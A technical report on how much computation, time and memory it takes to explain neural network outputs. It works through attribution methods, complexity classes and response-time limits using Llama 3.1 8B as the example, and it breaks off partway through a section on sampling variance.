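# The computational cost of explaining neural networks

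## What an explanation costs and how the cost is measured

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, which training tunes until the function gives the right outputs on example data. Many networks' parameters are public, but reading them explains almost nothing, because even a small language model has billions of them and hardly any means something on its own. People who want to know why a network produced an output, or how it works in general, therefore have to run further computations. They rerun the network on altered inputs, measure how small changes spread through it, or train a second model to break the network's internal numbers into readable parts. Researchers mostly call this work explainable AI when the aim is to justify particular outputs, and mechanistic interpretability when the aim is to reverse-engineer the network.

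Explaining a neural network takes processor time, memory and money. Depending on the question, explaining the same network can take anywhere from a fraction of the computation used in an ordinary run to more than anyone will ever perform.

### Five kinds of explanation

Suppose a bank's model approves a loan when the applicant has a steady income and also has a clean credit record, a guarantor, or both. The model has three yes/no inputs, called input features. An applicant who has all three gets the loan and wants to know why.

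An *attribution* gives each input feature a score for its contribution to the output. The best-known recipe is the Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory and averages a feature's effect over all subsets of the other features. Write $f(S)$ for the output when only the features in the set $S$ are present, out of $M$ features in all. The score of feature $i$ is then

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{S \not\ni i} \binom{M-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[f(S\cup\{i\}) - f(S)\big].$$

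If approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, income scores 2/3 in the loan example and the other two features score 1/6 each. Income scores higher because it changes the decision whenever the applicant has a credit record or a guarantor, while the credit record changes it only when the applicant has an income and no guarantor.

A *sufficient reason* is a set of input features that fixes the output whatever values the other features take. The applicant has two minimal sufficient reasons: income with a clean record, and income with a guarantor. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a journal that lets software reject papers. The software rejects one paper because it is over ten pages long and its font is smaller than 11 points, and nothing else in the paper could have changed the decision.

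A *counterfactual* is a change to the input that would have altered the output, preferably the smallest such change. Here it is the loss of the income. If only the credit record went bad, the guarantor would still secure the loan. Chuang, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Efficient XAI Techniques* that a counterfactual meant for real applicants should also be a change the person can act on, and that each added requirement makes the search slower.

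So the guarantor has a positive score, belongs to one of the two minimal sufficient reasons, and does not appear in the smallest counterfactual. All three answers are correct, but they are different kinds of explanation, and the computation required can be stated only for a particular kind.

All three answers concern one applicant, which makes them local explanations. A global explanation holds for all inputs: no applicant without a steady income gets the loan. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, define the global version of a sufficient reason as a partial list of feature values under which every possible input receives the same classification. (They call sufficient reasons "abductive" and counterfactuals "contrastive" explanations, and both pairs of names are in common use.)

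The explanations so far relate a network's outputs to its inputs without examining the computation in between, which is the subject of mechanistic interpretability. A network computes in layers, each of which calculates new numbers from those the previous layer produced. The numbers a layer or a single neuron produces for a given input are its *activations*. A *circuit* is a part of the network that accounts for a given behaviour, even when the rest is left out. Finding one means searching among a great many possible parts. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a study of whether such explanations are unique, ran this search on very small networks, with two inputs and two hidden layers, trained to compute logic gates. Even for these networks, it tested only circuits that leave out more than 30 per cent of the components, because there would otherwise be too many candidates. The number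 of ways to interpret a single circuit also grows exponentially with its size.

The most ambitious product is a dictionary for the whole model. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a model that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is called an SAE feature, and researchers hope that a person can name what it represents, such as French text or a date. Each dictionary covers one layer, so covering the whole model requires a dictionary for every layer or a single larger model that handles many layers jointly. People can then use the features to describe circuits and outputs, though the dictionary does not explain any output by itself.

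### Units of cost

A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One run of the network from input to output is a *forward pass*. This is the natural unit for measuring the computation an explanation takes, because many methods run the network repeatedly.

Nearly all the arithmetic in a forward pass consists of multiplying activations by parameters and adding up the results. That makes one multiplication and one addition per parameter per token, or two floating-point operations (FLOPs). Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give the cost per token as

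$$C_{\text{forward}} \approx 2N + 2\,n_{\text{layer}}\,n_{\text{ctx}}\,d_{\text{model}},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $n_{\text{layer}}$ the number of layers, $n_{\text{ctx}}$ the number of tokens in the context and $d_{\text{model}}$ the width, meaning how many numbers the network carries from layer to layer for each token. The extra term pays for attention, the step that combines information from different tokens. With short prompts it hardly matters.

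A *backward pass* runs from the output back to the input and computes gradients, which measure how much a small change to each number along the way would change the output. It takes about as much compute as two forward passes. *CWM* (2025), a report on a language model for code, derives this figure from the two gradients every layer needs, one with respect to its weights and one with respect to its inputs, each of which takes about as much work as the forward computation. Training runs a forward and a backward pass on every token, which gives the usual figure of 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, still used in *ScAn-Bench* (2026). An explanation doesn't change the weights, so careful software can skip the weight gradients and save about half of the backward pass. The later calculations in this report still count a backward pass as two forward passes, which is therefore a cautious estimate.

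FLOPs measure the total amount of computation. *Latency*, the time between asking for an explanation and receiving it, also depends on how much of that computation can run in parallel. A method that needs a thousand independent forward passes can spread them over a hundred processors and finish about a hundred times sooner, with the same total compute. This doesn't work for steps that each depend on the result of the previous one. Memory is a separate limit, because the parameters and any activations the method needs to keep have to fit on the processor.

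The remaining distinction is between computation done once per model and computation repeated for every explanation. If the first takes $F$ and the second takes $q$ per explanation, the total computational cost of $n$ explanations is $F + nq$. Chuang and colleagues use this distinction to sort methods for speeding up explanations. Some methods reduce the computation for each explanation but still start afresh for every input. Others train an *amortised explainer*, a model that predicts explanations, so that each new one takes a single pass through it. Suppose that training such an explainer takes as much computation as a million forward passes, and that it replaces a method needing a thousand per explanation. Training it would save computation only after about a thousand explanations, so it would not help a team that wants fifty.

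### The example model

All the worked calculations use Llama 3.1 8B, a language model whose parameters Meta released for download in July 2024. It is small and old by the standards of 2026, but its dimensions are public, it fits on one processor, and the computation for larger models can be estimated roughly by proportion. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper, gives it 32 layers and a width of 4,096, and puts its training text at about 15 trillion tokens. The model has 8.03 billion parameters, according to *From LLM to Silicon* (2026), a study of chip design that uses the same model. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, the weights take up about 16 gigabytes.

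A prompt of 1,000 tokens, roughly a page and a half of English, therefore costs

$$2 \times (8\times10^{9}) \times 1{,}000 = 1.6\times10^{13}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

To convert this FLOP count into time, we assume a single graphics processor (GPU) that performs $2\times10^{14}$ useful FLOPs per second. At that rate the forward pass takes 0.08 seconds. The later calculations all use this speed, so anyone with faster or slower hardware can rescale the times by a single factor.

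The assumed speed is moderate. Meta trained the model on NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre GPU advertised at 1,979 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit format common in machine learning. That figure applies only if the hardware can skip certain zeros in the weights; otherwise it halves, to about $10^{15}$ (NVIDIA, 2024). Real programs reach only part of this speed. When Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, each GPU performed between 380 and 430 trillion useful FLOPs per second. For the 8B model, the rate can be calculated from the model card of Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, which lists 1.46 million GPU-hours of training. Six FLOPs for each of 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens make $7.2\times10^{23}$ FLOP, or about $1.4\times10^{14}$ per GPU per second. Over this range of speeds, the 0.08 seconds would become 0.04 to 0.12 seconds.

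The rule of two FLOPs per parameter is a good approximation at this prompt length. It leaves out attention, which adds 1.6 per cent. The round figure of 8 billion parameters is also slightly too high, because about half a billion of them are in a lookup table that converts tokens into numbers without multiplication. But the attention term overtakes the parameter term at around 60,000 tokens, and at the model's maximum of 128,000 it is twice as large, so counting parameters alone would miss two thirds of the work.

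The 0.08 seconds also covers only the processing of a prompt, where the GPU handles all the tokens together. The GPU generates text one token at a time, and for each new token it has to fetch all 16 gigabytes of weights from memory. At the H100's 3.35 terabytes per second, this takes about 5 milliseconds, roughly sixty times longer than the arithmetic for that token. Generating a 200-token explanation therefore takes at least about a second, however few FLOPs it needs.

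### How cost grows

The total computation depends on how much each run takes and how many runs a method needs, a number that can grow with the size of the problem. Computer scientists describe this growth in *big-O notation*, which keeps the dominant trend and drops constant factors. A method that takes $O(M)$ runs for $M$ input features needs about twice as many runs when the number of features doubles, and one that takes $O(M^2)$ needs about four times as many. With $O(2^M)$, each added feature roughly doubles the number of runs.

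Shapley values computed directly from the definition belong to the last group, because there are $2^M$ subsets of features to evaluate. On the example model, if a 1,000-token prompt is divided into 10 blocks and each block is treated as a feature, the 1,024 forward passes take 82 seconds. With 20 blocks they take 23 hours, and with 30 nearly three years. Treating every token as a feature would require $2^{1000}$ passes, a 302-digit number. Adding hardware cannot offset this growth, so practical methods estimate the values from a sample of the subsets.

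For some questions, any exact method seems bound to involve this kind of growth, and complexity theory classifies questions accordingly. We can illustrate each class with the loan model if we imagine it has hundreds of yes/no features instead of three.

- *P* contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. Working out the verdict for one given applicant is in P: it takes one forward pass.
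- *NP* contains the yes/no problems for which a "yes" comes with evidence that one can check in polynomial time, and a problem is *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as everything in NP. Can the verdict be reversed by altering at most five of the applicant's answers? Anyone who holds a suitable alteration can check it with one forward pass, but finding it may mean trying a vast number of combinations.
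- *#P* (pronounced "sharp P") contains the corresponding counting problems, and *#P-hard* problems are at least as hard as all of those. Of all possible applicants with a steady income, how many get the loan? In the three-feature version the answer is three out of four.
- The *second level of the polynomial hierarchy*, written $\Sigma_2^p$, contains problems of the form "is there something that works against every possible case?" Is there a set of at most five answers that guarantees this verdict whatever the other answers are? Here even a correct proposal is hard to check, because one must rule out every exception.

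These examples are the counterfactual, the count behind a statement of probability, and the short sufficient reason. Barceló and colleagues proved that for multilayer perceptrons, which are plain layered networks, each is among the hardest problems in its class. Half a century of searching has produced no fast algorithm for NP-hard problems, and most experts believe none exist, though nobody has proved it. The classification describes the worst case as networks grow, so particular networks can still be easy. For example, the original loan model has eight possible inputs, so a table with eight rows answers every question about it.

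### One answer and a whole model

An explanation can arrive too late to be useful to someone who has just received an output. When explaining a single output, the relevant measure is therefore latency, compared with how long the person is willing to wait. *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the Vector Institute in Toronto, gives the example of a radiologist reading a stroke patient's scan. A full map of what drove the software's finding would delay treatment when every minute counts, so a hospital may prefer a faster, less complete explanation. The example is illustrative and includes no measured times. The survey by Chuang and colleagues reports that SHAP, a widely used tool for estimating Shapley values, took around 27 seconds to explain the classification of one image of 32 by 32 pixels.

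A developer or an auditor who wants to understand the model as a whole can wait for weeks. For them the constraint is the total bill, which depends on how much text they run through the model while they study it. The same arithmetic covers both situations:

| Work on the example model | FLOP | Time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass, 1,000-token prompt | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 0.08 seconds |
| Forward and backward pass, same prompt | 4.8 × 10¹³ | 0.24 seconds |
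| 1,000 forward passes, same prompt | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 80 seconds |
| Forward passes over 1 billion tokens | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ | 22 hours |
| Forward passes over all 15 trillion training tokens | 2.4 × 10²³ | 38 years |
| Training the model | 7.2 × 10²³ | 114 years |

The 80 seconds needed for a thousand forward passes is negligible in an audit but a long wait for a customer at a screen. One GPU can process a billion tokens in a day, which a small research group can easily manage, but this only produces the activations. Training dictionaries on them for all 32 layers takes additional compute, and storing the activations first also takes disk space.

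## How fast an interactive explanation must be

Setting a time limit first makes it easier to choose an explanation method, because the limit caps the number of forward passes and so immediately rules out some methods. Software designers have used such limits since the 1960s.

### The classic limits

Miller (1968), in *Response time in man-computer conversational transactions*, argued that different kinds of exchange between a person and a computer need different time limits. He considered seventeen kinds and proposed an acceptable delay for nearly all of them. A key press should register within 0.1 seconds, and a clerk who looks up records all day should get each one within two seconds. A question that makes the computer search and combine records may take four seconds. An engineer who has just written a short program may stay at the terminal and keep thinking about the problem if the result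 comes within 15 seconds.

Miller based these figures on short-term memory. People who wait for an answer must keep the question and their purpose in mind, and they become aware of waiting after about two seconds. They tolerate longer waits after completing a step. For example, a designer who has just worked out an idea will wait a minute or two. Miller also expected efficiency to drop suddenly at certain delays rather than steadily. Once people have started thinking about something else, a ten-second delay may be no better than a one-minute delay. At about 15 seconds he considered the conversation over, and he advised system designers to free the user for other work.

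Explaining a model's output is more like the record search or the engineer's program than like a key press, so the limit, based on Miller's figures, is probably between 4 and 15 seconds.

Most designers know a shorter list of three limits, which Nielsen, a usability consultant, has recommended since 1993. *The Need for Speed in AI* (Nielsen, 2023) applies them to AI tools. If a result appears within 0.1 seconds, people feel that they caused it. If it appears within 1 second, they notice the delay but keep their train of thought. They can keep their attention on the goal for about 10 seconds. Nielsen says that he based the limits roughly on Miller's, and that they have lasted because the speed of the human nervous system is fixed.

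Neither Miller nor Nielsen tested his response-time limits. Miller called his "the best calculated guesses" and asked for trials with practised users doing real work. In *Magic numbers*, Dubuc (2018) traced the citations and found no experiment behind either list. He did find an experiment on the shortest limit, 0.1 seconds, by Forch and colleagues (2017). Twenty students using a mouse began to notice delays at between 34 and 137 milliseconds, with an average of 65. Dubuc thought this refuted the limit, but according to a reply in the Web Performance Calendar, it confirmed the limit because Nielsen had only written "about" 0.1 seconds.

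The three numbers have some basis in psychology. An unsigned online bibliography, feelsfast, traces them to estimates of how long people need to perceive something (0.1 seconds), respond to it (1 second) and complete a small unit of work (10 seconds). But those estimates don't show how much harm a longer wait does.

### What delay does to people

Even short delays can affect how people use analysis tools. In an experiment, Liu and Heer (2014), *The Effects of Interactive Latency on Exploratory Visual Analysis*, had people explore data in interactive charts while thinking aloud, and added half a second to the response time in one condition. With the delay, participants did less, looked at less of the data, and made observations, generalisations and hypotheses at a lower rate. Battle (2017), in a thesis on visualisation systems, found that latency affects people more when they already know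 the subject. This is relevant to interactive explanations because many people who question a model's outputs, such as doctors and credit analysts, are experts.

Chatbot users seem far more patient. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction and Perception*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 240 people to wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds for the first word of every answer, after which the text appeared at a fixed pace. Participants sent about as many prompts whatever the delay. On a seven-point scale, those who waited 2 seconds rated the answers slightly less thoughtful (5.76) than those who waited 9 seconds (6.09) or 20 (6.11). Many of those who noticed a delay took it as a sign that the system was thinking. However, the participants were paid and had three tasks to finish, so they had a reason to keep going that ordinary users lack.

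*Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied people who were free to leave, using 324,029 conversations on compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and compare the answers. Visitors asked a follow-up question in 23 per cent of conversations, and each doubling of the wait lowered that share by about 1.3 percentage points. Hard questions take longer to answer and might also discourage follow-ups, so the researchers made a second estimate from delays caused by congested servers. The second estimate was about the same but had a wide margin of error.

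Nearly all of the loss in follow-ups came from the slowest fifth of conversations. Across the other four fifths, where typical waits ranged from 10 to 40 seconds, the share of follow-ups hardly changed. In the slowest tenth, where the typical wait was 111 seconds, the share was 3.6 percentage points lower than in the fastest tenth. These waits include the time until the last word of the answer, and visitors could read the text as it appeared, so 40 seconds in front of a blank screen could well reduce follow-ups more.

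People can judge an answer more harshly because it appears quickly. For some repeated questions, compar:IA showed a stored answer almost at once instead of having the chatbot generate a new one on screen. Chen and colleagues compared 265 texts that visitors had seen both ways. The texts won 57 per cent of their decisive votes when they appeared gradually, but only 29 per cent when they appeared almost at once. Visitors also called the texts superficial or incorrect more often when they appeared almost at once. If people react to explanations the same way, user ratings are not a reliable way to tell whether a fast method produces worse explanations than a slow one.

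All of this evidence concerns charts and chatbot answers. Experiments that vary how long people wait for an explanation of a model's output seem to be rare. Chuang and colleagues assume that real-time explanations are needed, and applying the 1-second and 10-second limits to explanations is also an assumption. The experiments support a weaker claim, that a half-second delay matters when people manipulate data directly, while people reading an answer as it appears tolerate tens of seconds.

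### From seconds to forward passes

On the example model, with one GPU and a 1,000-token prompt, a forward pass takes 0.08 seconds, and a forward and backward pass together take 0.24. The limits then convert as follows:

| Wait | Where the limit comes from | Forward passes | Forward and backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | Nielsen: feels instantaneous | 1 | 0 |
| 1 second | Nielsen: train of thought survives | 12 | 4 |
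| 2 seconds | Miller: general limit in mid-task | 25 | 8 |
| 4 seconds | Miller: question that needs a search | 50 | 16 |
| 10 seconds | Nielsen: attention drifts | 125 | 41 |
| 15 seconds | Miller: conversation is over | 187 | 62 |

At the GPU speeds given earlier, a model can run about 80 to 250 forward passes in ten seconds. Computing exact Shapley values for a prompt divided into six blocks takes 64 passes, which fits within that time. A seventh block doubles the count to 128, which is too many for the slower GPUs. Leaving out each of ten paragraphs in turn and rerunning the prompt takes ten passes, or about a second.

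Usually the explanation can't have the whole wait to itself. The network connection, the interpretation of the user's question and the wording of the reply all take time. If $T$ is the limit, $t_0$ the time that everything else takes, $t_{\text{pass}}$ the time for one forward pass and $G$ the number of GPUs, the number of passes available is roughly

$$n \approx G\,\frac{T - t_0}{t_{\text{pass}}}.$$

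The factor $G$ applies only to independent passes. A thousand independent passes take 80 seconds on one GPU, 10 seconds on eight and 1 second on eighty, for the same total compute. A step-by-step search can still run only about 125 steps in ten seconds. Engineers can split a single pass across several GPUs, but the GPUs then have to exchange results at every layer, so the speed-up is less than proportional to the number of GPUs.

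*Batching* means running several inputs through the network together, so that the GPU fetches the weights from memory once for all of them. It doesn't reduce the arithmetic, so it helps only when the GPU would otherwise be waiting for memory. Fetching the weights takes 5 milliseconds. The arithmetic for a 1,000-token prompt takes about sixteen times as long, so batching gains little. The arithmetic for a 20-token prompt takes only 1.6 milliseconds, so batching raises the maximum from 200 prompts per second to about 600. But a batch delivers all its results at the end, so one user's request may have to wait for other people's.

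Low latency can cost more money even when the total compute stays the same. A team that keeps eighty GPUs ready to answer within a second, but receives one question a minute, leaves them idle for 59 seconds out of every 60. Sharing the GPUs among many users solves that problem but creates queues. Chen and colleagues also analysed 4.4 million ChatGPT replies. The median reply took 6 seconds, but one in twenty took more than 43. Since slow answers caused most of the harm on compar:IA, a time limit should apply to roughly the slowest 5 per cent of explanations rather than to the average.

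### Three kinds of use

TalkToModel lets people question a trained model in ordinary language. A user might ask which features mattered most for a prediction, and then what would happen if one of them changed. Each answer prompts the next question, so users ask fewer questions when answers are slow. A sensible target is a first useful result within a second or two and the full answer within 10 seconds, though this is a judgement based on the classic response-time limits, not an established threshold. If interpreting the question takes one second and wording a 200-token reply takes another, 8 seconds remain for computing the explanation, enough for 100 forward passes on one GPU.

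Nielsen advises designers of slow tools to deliver the most important part of a result first. Attribution methods that work by sampling suit this approach well, because they can show rough scores after a few passes and refine them while the user reads. But the feature ranking may change after the user has begun to draw conclusions from it.

When an operator has to act on an alert, the process being supervised sets the deadline. Miller wrote that when other work depends on a person's answer, operating demands determine the acceptable delay. Suppose an analyst has 30 seconds to release or block a suspicious payment, and needs 15 to read the alert and its explanation and 5 to act. That leaves 10 seconds to compute the explanation, enough for 125 forward passes at 80 milliseconds each. An explanation that arrives a few seconds late is useless for that payment.

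Reading time is part of this budget, and designers can shorten it. *Less or More*, a 2025 study of explanations on very small screens, found that the way software presented an explanation affected how quickly people acted on a recommendation. People may also read less than designers expect. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) describes an online experiment in which participants made yes/no decisions with the help of an AI suggestion. Some also saw an explanation, presented as coloured highlights, text or a bar chart. Many of them spent very little time on the explanations, and some clearly did not look at them in detail. An elaborate explanation may therefore take up seconds that the operator needs and still go unread.

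The software only has to explain predictions that raise an alert, and it can start computing as soon as the model raises one, before the operator looks at the screen. Where the deadline allows, a pause may be useful. Tan and colleagues cite earlier work in which well-designed delays helped people tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and rely less blindly on the AI.

If a company runs the example model on 10 million prompts a day, the predictions alone keep about 9 GPUs busy around the clock. An explanation that takes 12 forward passes meets the one-second limit, but explaining every output this way would take another 111 GPUs. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the explanations would cost about $5,300 a day and the predictions about $440. If each explanation took a thousand passes, the company would need more than 9,000 GPUs and spend about $440,000 a day.

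The same problem arises with much smaller models. Chuang and colleagues report that SHAP took 0.99 seconds per explanation on a census dataset with 13 features, using 4,000 samples. A person at a screen would accept that wait, but 10 million explanations a day would take 114 days of processor time. An amortised explainer took 0.00015 seconds per explanation, or 25 minutes for the whole day's load. If nobody is waiting for an explanation, the service can also run large batches at night, when hardware is often idle.

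### When the explanation can wait

Many explanations are not needed within seconds. An applicant who appeals against a refused loan expects a reply within days. An auditor works for weeks, and Ramachandram and colleagues list auditing and retrospective analysis among the main uses of methods that explain a model after training. With one GPU, an hour allows 45,000 forward passes, enough for exact Shapley values over 15 blocks of text. A ten-second limit on such work reduces accuracy with no benefit. Explaining only the outputs that people ask about often takes less computation, but it is possible only if the company has kept the input and the exact version of the model. For the example model, each stored version takes 16 gigabytes.

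Delaying an explanation can do harm when an earlier one could have changed what happened. *Explainability and the Fourth AI Revolution* (2021) imagines a self-driving car that swerves and so avoids a cyclist, but later explains that it swerved to celebrate the anniversary of its manufacture. The reason is unacceptable even though the outcome was good, and a delayed explanation at least reveals this before the car swerves again. If the car had hit someone, the same explanation would have come too late. The paper therefore prefers, where possible, a system that proposes a decision with its explanation and waits for a person to approve it before acting. This is safer, but it gives a deadline to an explanation that could otherwise have waited, because the decision is delayed until the explanation arrives.

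It is harder to say how fast explanations must be for debugging. A developer usually has no deadline and can wait 80 seconds for one explanation, but developers rarely ask only one question. Fifty explanations in a row at that speed would take more than an hour, in waits too short for other work. Miller suspected that such interruptions make people settle for a result after fewer experiments. Nielsen (2025), in *Slow AI*, sees a related problem with AI tasks that run for hours, where users forget what they were doing and why. So developers who are still looking for the cause of a fault need at least rough answers at the speed of a dialogue. Once they have a definite hypothesis to test, they can leave the accurate computation to run overnight.

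Which case applies depends on what would happen if the explanation arrived a day late. If someone would already have acted on the output, and nobody could undo the action, the explanation has to arrive before the action. If the delay would only stop someone from asking the next question, the limits for a dialogue apply. A bank can face both situations with the same model. A loan officer who has to read the explanation before approving an application needs it within seconds, while a customer who appeals against the decision can wait until the next day.

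## Counting the cost of input attributions

Attribution methods range from a plain gradient, which takes one forward and one backward pass, to exact Shapley values for every token, which are infeasible to compute for a 1,000-token prompt. The methods also measure different things, so a score that takes little compute does not always approximate one that takes more.

All of these methods need the model's output as a single number, which we call $f$. For a classifier, this can be a score such as the one for the predicted class. For models that write text, *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the probability of the original answer. It removes part of the prompt and measures how much less likely the same answer becomes. One forward pass over the prompt and answer together gives this probability, so the model doesn't have to write a new answer each time. If the answer is short, the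 pass still takes about 0.08 seconds on the example model.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

The example model turns each token into a list of 4,096 numbers before the first layer. Call this list $x_i$ for token $i$. A backward pass computes the gradient $\partial f/\partial x_i$, a second list of the same length. A common score multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products:

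$$\phi_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

A single backward pass computes the gradients for all tokens, so the number of passes doesn't grow with the number of features. Scoring the whole 1,000-token prompt takes 0.24 seconds.

The gradient can miss an input's importance because it measures only the effect of slight changes. Suppose a lender's score rises from 0 at no income to 1 at \$40,000 and then stays level. For an applicant who earns \$60,000, an extra dollar would not change the score, so the gradient is zero and income gets no credit, even though the score would drop to 0 without any income.

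*Integrated gradients* correct this by averaging the gradient along a path. The path starts at a baseline input $x'$, such as a list of zeros for every token, and ends at the real input in $m$ equal steps:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\Big).$$

For the lender, five steps from a baseline of zero income fall at \$12,000, \$24,000, \$36,000, \$48,000 and \$60,000. The slope is 1/40,000 at the first three points and zero at the other two, which gives income a score of $60{,}000 \times \tfrac{3}{5} \times \tfrac{1}{40{,}000} = 0.9$. With fifty steps the score is 0.99, and the exact answer is 1. With enough steps, the scores of all features add up to the difference between $f(x)$ and $f(x')$, so checking whether the number of steps was sufficient takes little computation.

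Fifty steps on the example model take $50 \times 0.24 = 12$ seconds. The steps are independent, so they can be split across several GPUs. The scores also depend on the choice of baseline, which has no obvious right answer for text, and more compute does not help with that choice. The points along the path are blends of token and baseline that match no real prompt, so the network may behave oddly on them.

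### The memory that gradients need

In an ordinary forward pass, the GPU can discard a layer's activations once later layers no longer need them. A backward pass uses those activations to compute gradients, so the GPU has to keep them for all 32 layers. From the example model's published dimensions, we estimate that it must store 50,000 to 60,000 numbers per token in each layer. At two bytes each, the activations for a 1,000-token prompt take up 3 to 4 gigabytes, in addition to the 16 gigabytes of weights.

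An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, which is enough for a short prompt, but at around 20,000 tokens the activations and the weights together no longer fit. The estimate also assumes software that never stores the full table of attention weights, which has an entry for every pair of tokens. Storing that table would add 2 gigabytes at 1,000 tokens and 200 gigabytes at 10,000.

*Recomputation*, also called gradient checkpointing, saves memory but takes more time. The GPU keeps only the input to each layer, which is 4,096 numbers per token, and recalculates the layer's other activations when the backward pass reaches it. For the 1,000-token prompt, memory falls to about 0.4 gigabytes. The recalculation amounts to one more forward pass, so a gradient takes 0.32 seconds instead of 0.24, and integrated gradients take 16 seconds instead of 12. The extra time isn't worthwhile when memory is plentiful,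 but at the model's maximum of 128,000 tokens, the activations would take up more than 400 gigabytes without recomputation and about 50 with it, which fits on one GPU beside the weights.

### Methods that remove parts of the input

The remaining methods run only forward passes. They need about 0.1 gigabytes for activations at 1,000 tokens, and they work without access to the weights, as long as the model's provider returns probabilities.

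*Occlusion* removes one feature at a time and measures how much the output falls. If $U$ is the set of all $M$ features, then

$$\phi_i = f(U) - f(U \setminus \{i\}).$$

Removing each of the $M$ tokens in turn takes $M+1$ passes, or 80 seconds for 1,000 tokens. Software can roughly halve this time by reusing activations. The example model processes tokens from left to right, so removing one leaves the activations of all earlier tokens unchanged.

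In the loan example, occlusion gives income a score of 1 and both the credit record and the guarantor a score of 0, because each can stand in for the other. The credit record and the guarantor each have a Shapley value of 1/6. An applicant who trusted the zeros might give up the guarantor and let the credit record worsen, and would then lose the loan. Occlusion has the same problem when a prompt contains an important fact twice.

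For text, "removing" a word usually means replacing it with a placeholder. A prompt full of placeholders is unlike anything in the model's training text, so part of the measured change may come from the unusual input. All the methods in this group have this problem.

*LIME* removes many features at once, at random, and fits a linear model to the results. With $K$ altered inputs, each of which keeps only the features in a set $S_k$, it chooses the weights $w$ that minimise

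$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi(S_k)\Big(f(S_k) - w_0 - \sum_{i \in S_k} w_i\Big)^2,$$

often with a penalty that pushes small weights to zero. The factor $\pi(S_k)$ gives more influence to altered inputs that resemble the original, and $w_i$ is the score of feature $i$. The user chooses $K$. The standard lime software package draws 5,000 altered texts by default, which would take 6.7 minutes on the example model.

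LIME needs more computation when the model returns only text. Dehghani (2025), in *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE*, adapts LIME to such models by comparing whole answers, and measures running times with 60 altered prompts. On the example model, 60 forward passes take 5 seconds, but generating 60 answers of 200 tokens, one after another, takes at least a minute.

Exact Shapley values take $2^M$ passes. *KernelSHAP* estimates them with a regression very similar to LIME's. It requires the scores to add up to $f(U) - f(\emptyset)$ and weights each subset by

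$$w(S) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)},$$

which is largest for subsets that contain almost no features or almost all of them. If the regression included every subset, its coefficients would be exactly the Shapley values. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, credit this result to a proof from 1988. In practice KernelSHAP draws a sample of subsets. The shap software package sets the sample at $2M + 2{,}048$ unless the user asks for another number.

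| Method | Passes for 1,000 tokens | Arithmetic | Time on one GPU | Memory beyond the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0.08 + 0.16 s | 0.24 seconds | 3 to 4 GB |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 50 forward, 50 backward | 50 × 0.24 s | 12 seconds | 3 to 4 GB |
| Occlusion | 1,001 forward | 1,001 × 0.08 s | 80 seconds | 0.1 GB |
| KernelSHAP, default | 2 × 1,000 + 2,048 = 4,048 forward | 4,048 × 0.08 s | 5.4 minutes | 0.1 GB |
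| LIME, default | 5,000 forward | 5,000 × 0.08 s | 6.7 minutes | 0.1 GB |
| Exact Shapley values | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ forward | – | out of reach | 0.1 GB |

The 5.4-minute estimate is for KernelSHAP filling the gaps in each altered input in only one way. With tabular data, people usually fill them with values from a set of background examples and average the outputs, which takes a full round of passes for each example. With 100 background examples, the same explanation would take 9 hours.

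KernelSHAP's default number of passes suits small inputs. It covers all 2,048 subsets of 11 features, so the answer can be exact, but for a 1,000-token prompt it amounts to about four passes per token. Fumagalli and colleagues use about 100 passes per feature in their main comparison of estimators, which for this prompt would mean 100,000 passes and 2.2 hours. The default run, which takes 5.4 minutes and costs 18 cents at \$2 per GPU-hour, therefore gives a rather noisy answer.

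### Why sampled scores change from run to run

A sampling method estimates each score as an average over random subsets. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Shapley Value Estimation*, show that the usual estimators of Shapley values are all variations on such an average. If the subsets are independent, the variance of the average is the variance of a single term divided by the number of terms $K$. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so it shrinks only with the square root of $K$:

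$$\text{standard error} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{K}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of the individual terms. Halving the error takes four times as many passes, and one more correct decimal place takes a hundred times as many. For KernelSHAP on the example prompt, that would turn 5.4 minutes into 9 hours.

Suppose a classifier has called a film review positive. Adding the word "gripping" to a random subset of the other words tips the verdict to positive in 60 per cent of cases, and adding "charming" does so in 40 per cent. With subsets drawn as the Shapley formula requires, the true scores are 0.6 and 0.4. Two runs test each word on only ten subsets:

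| | "gripping" | "charming" | Top word |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 | "gripping" |
| Second run | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 | "charming" |
| True score | 0.6 | 0.4 | "gripping" |

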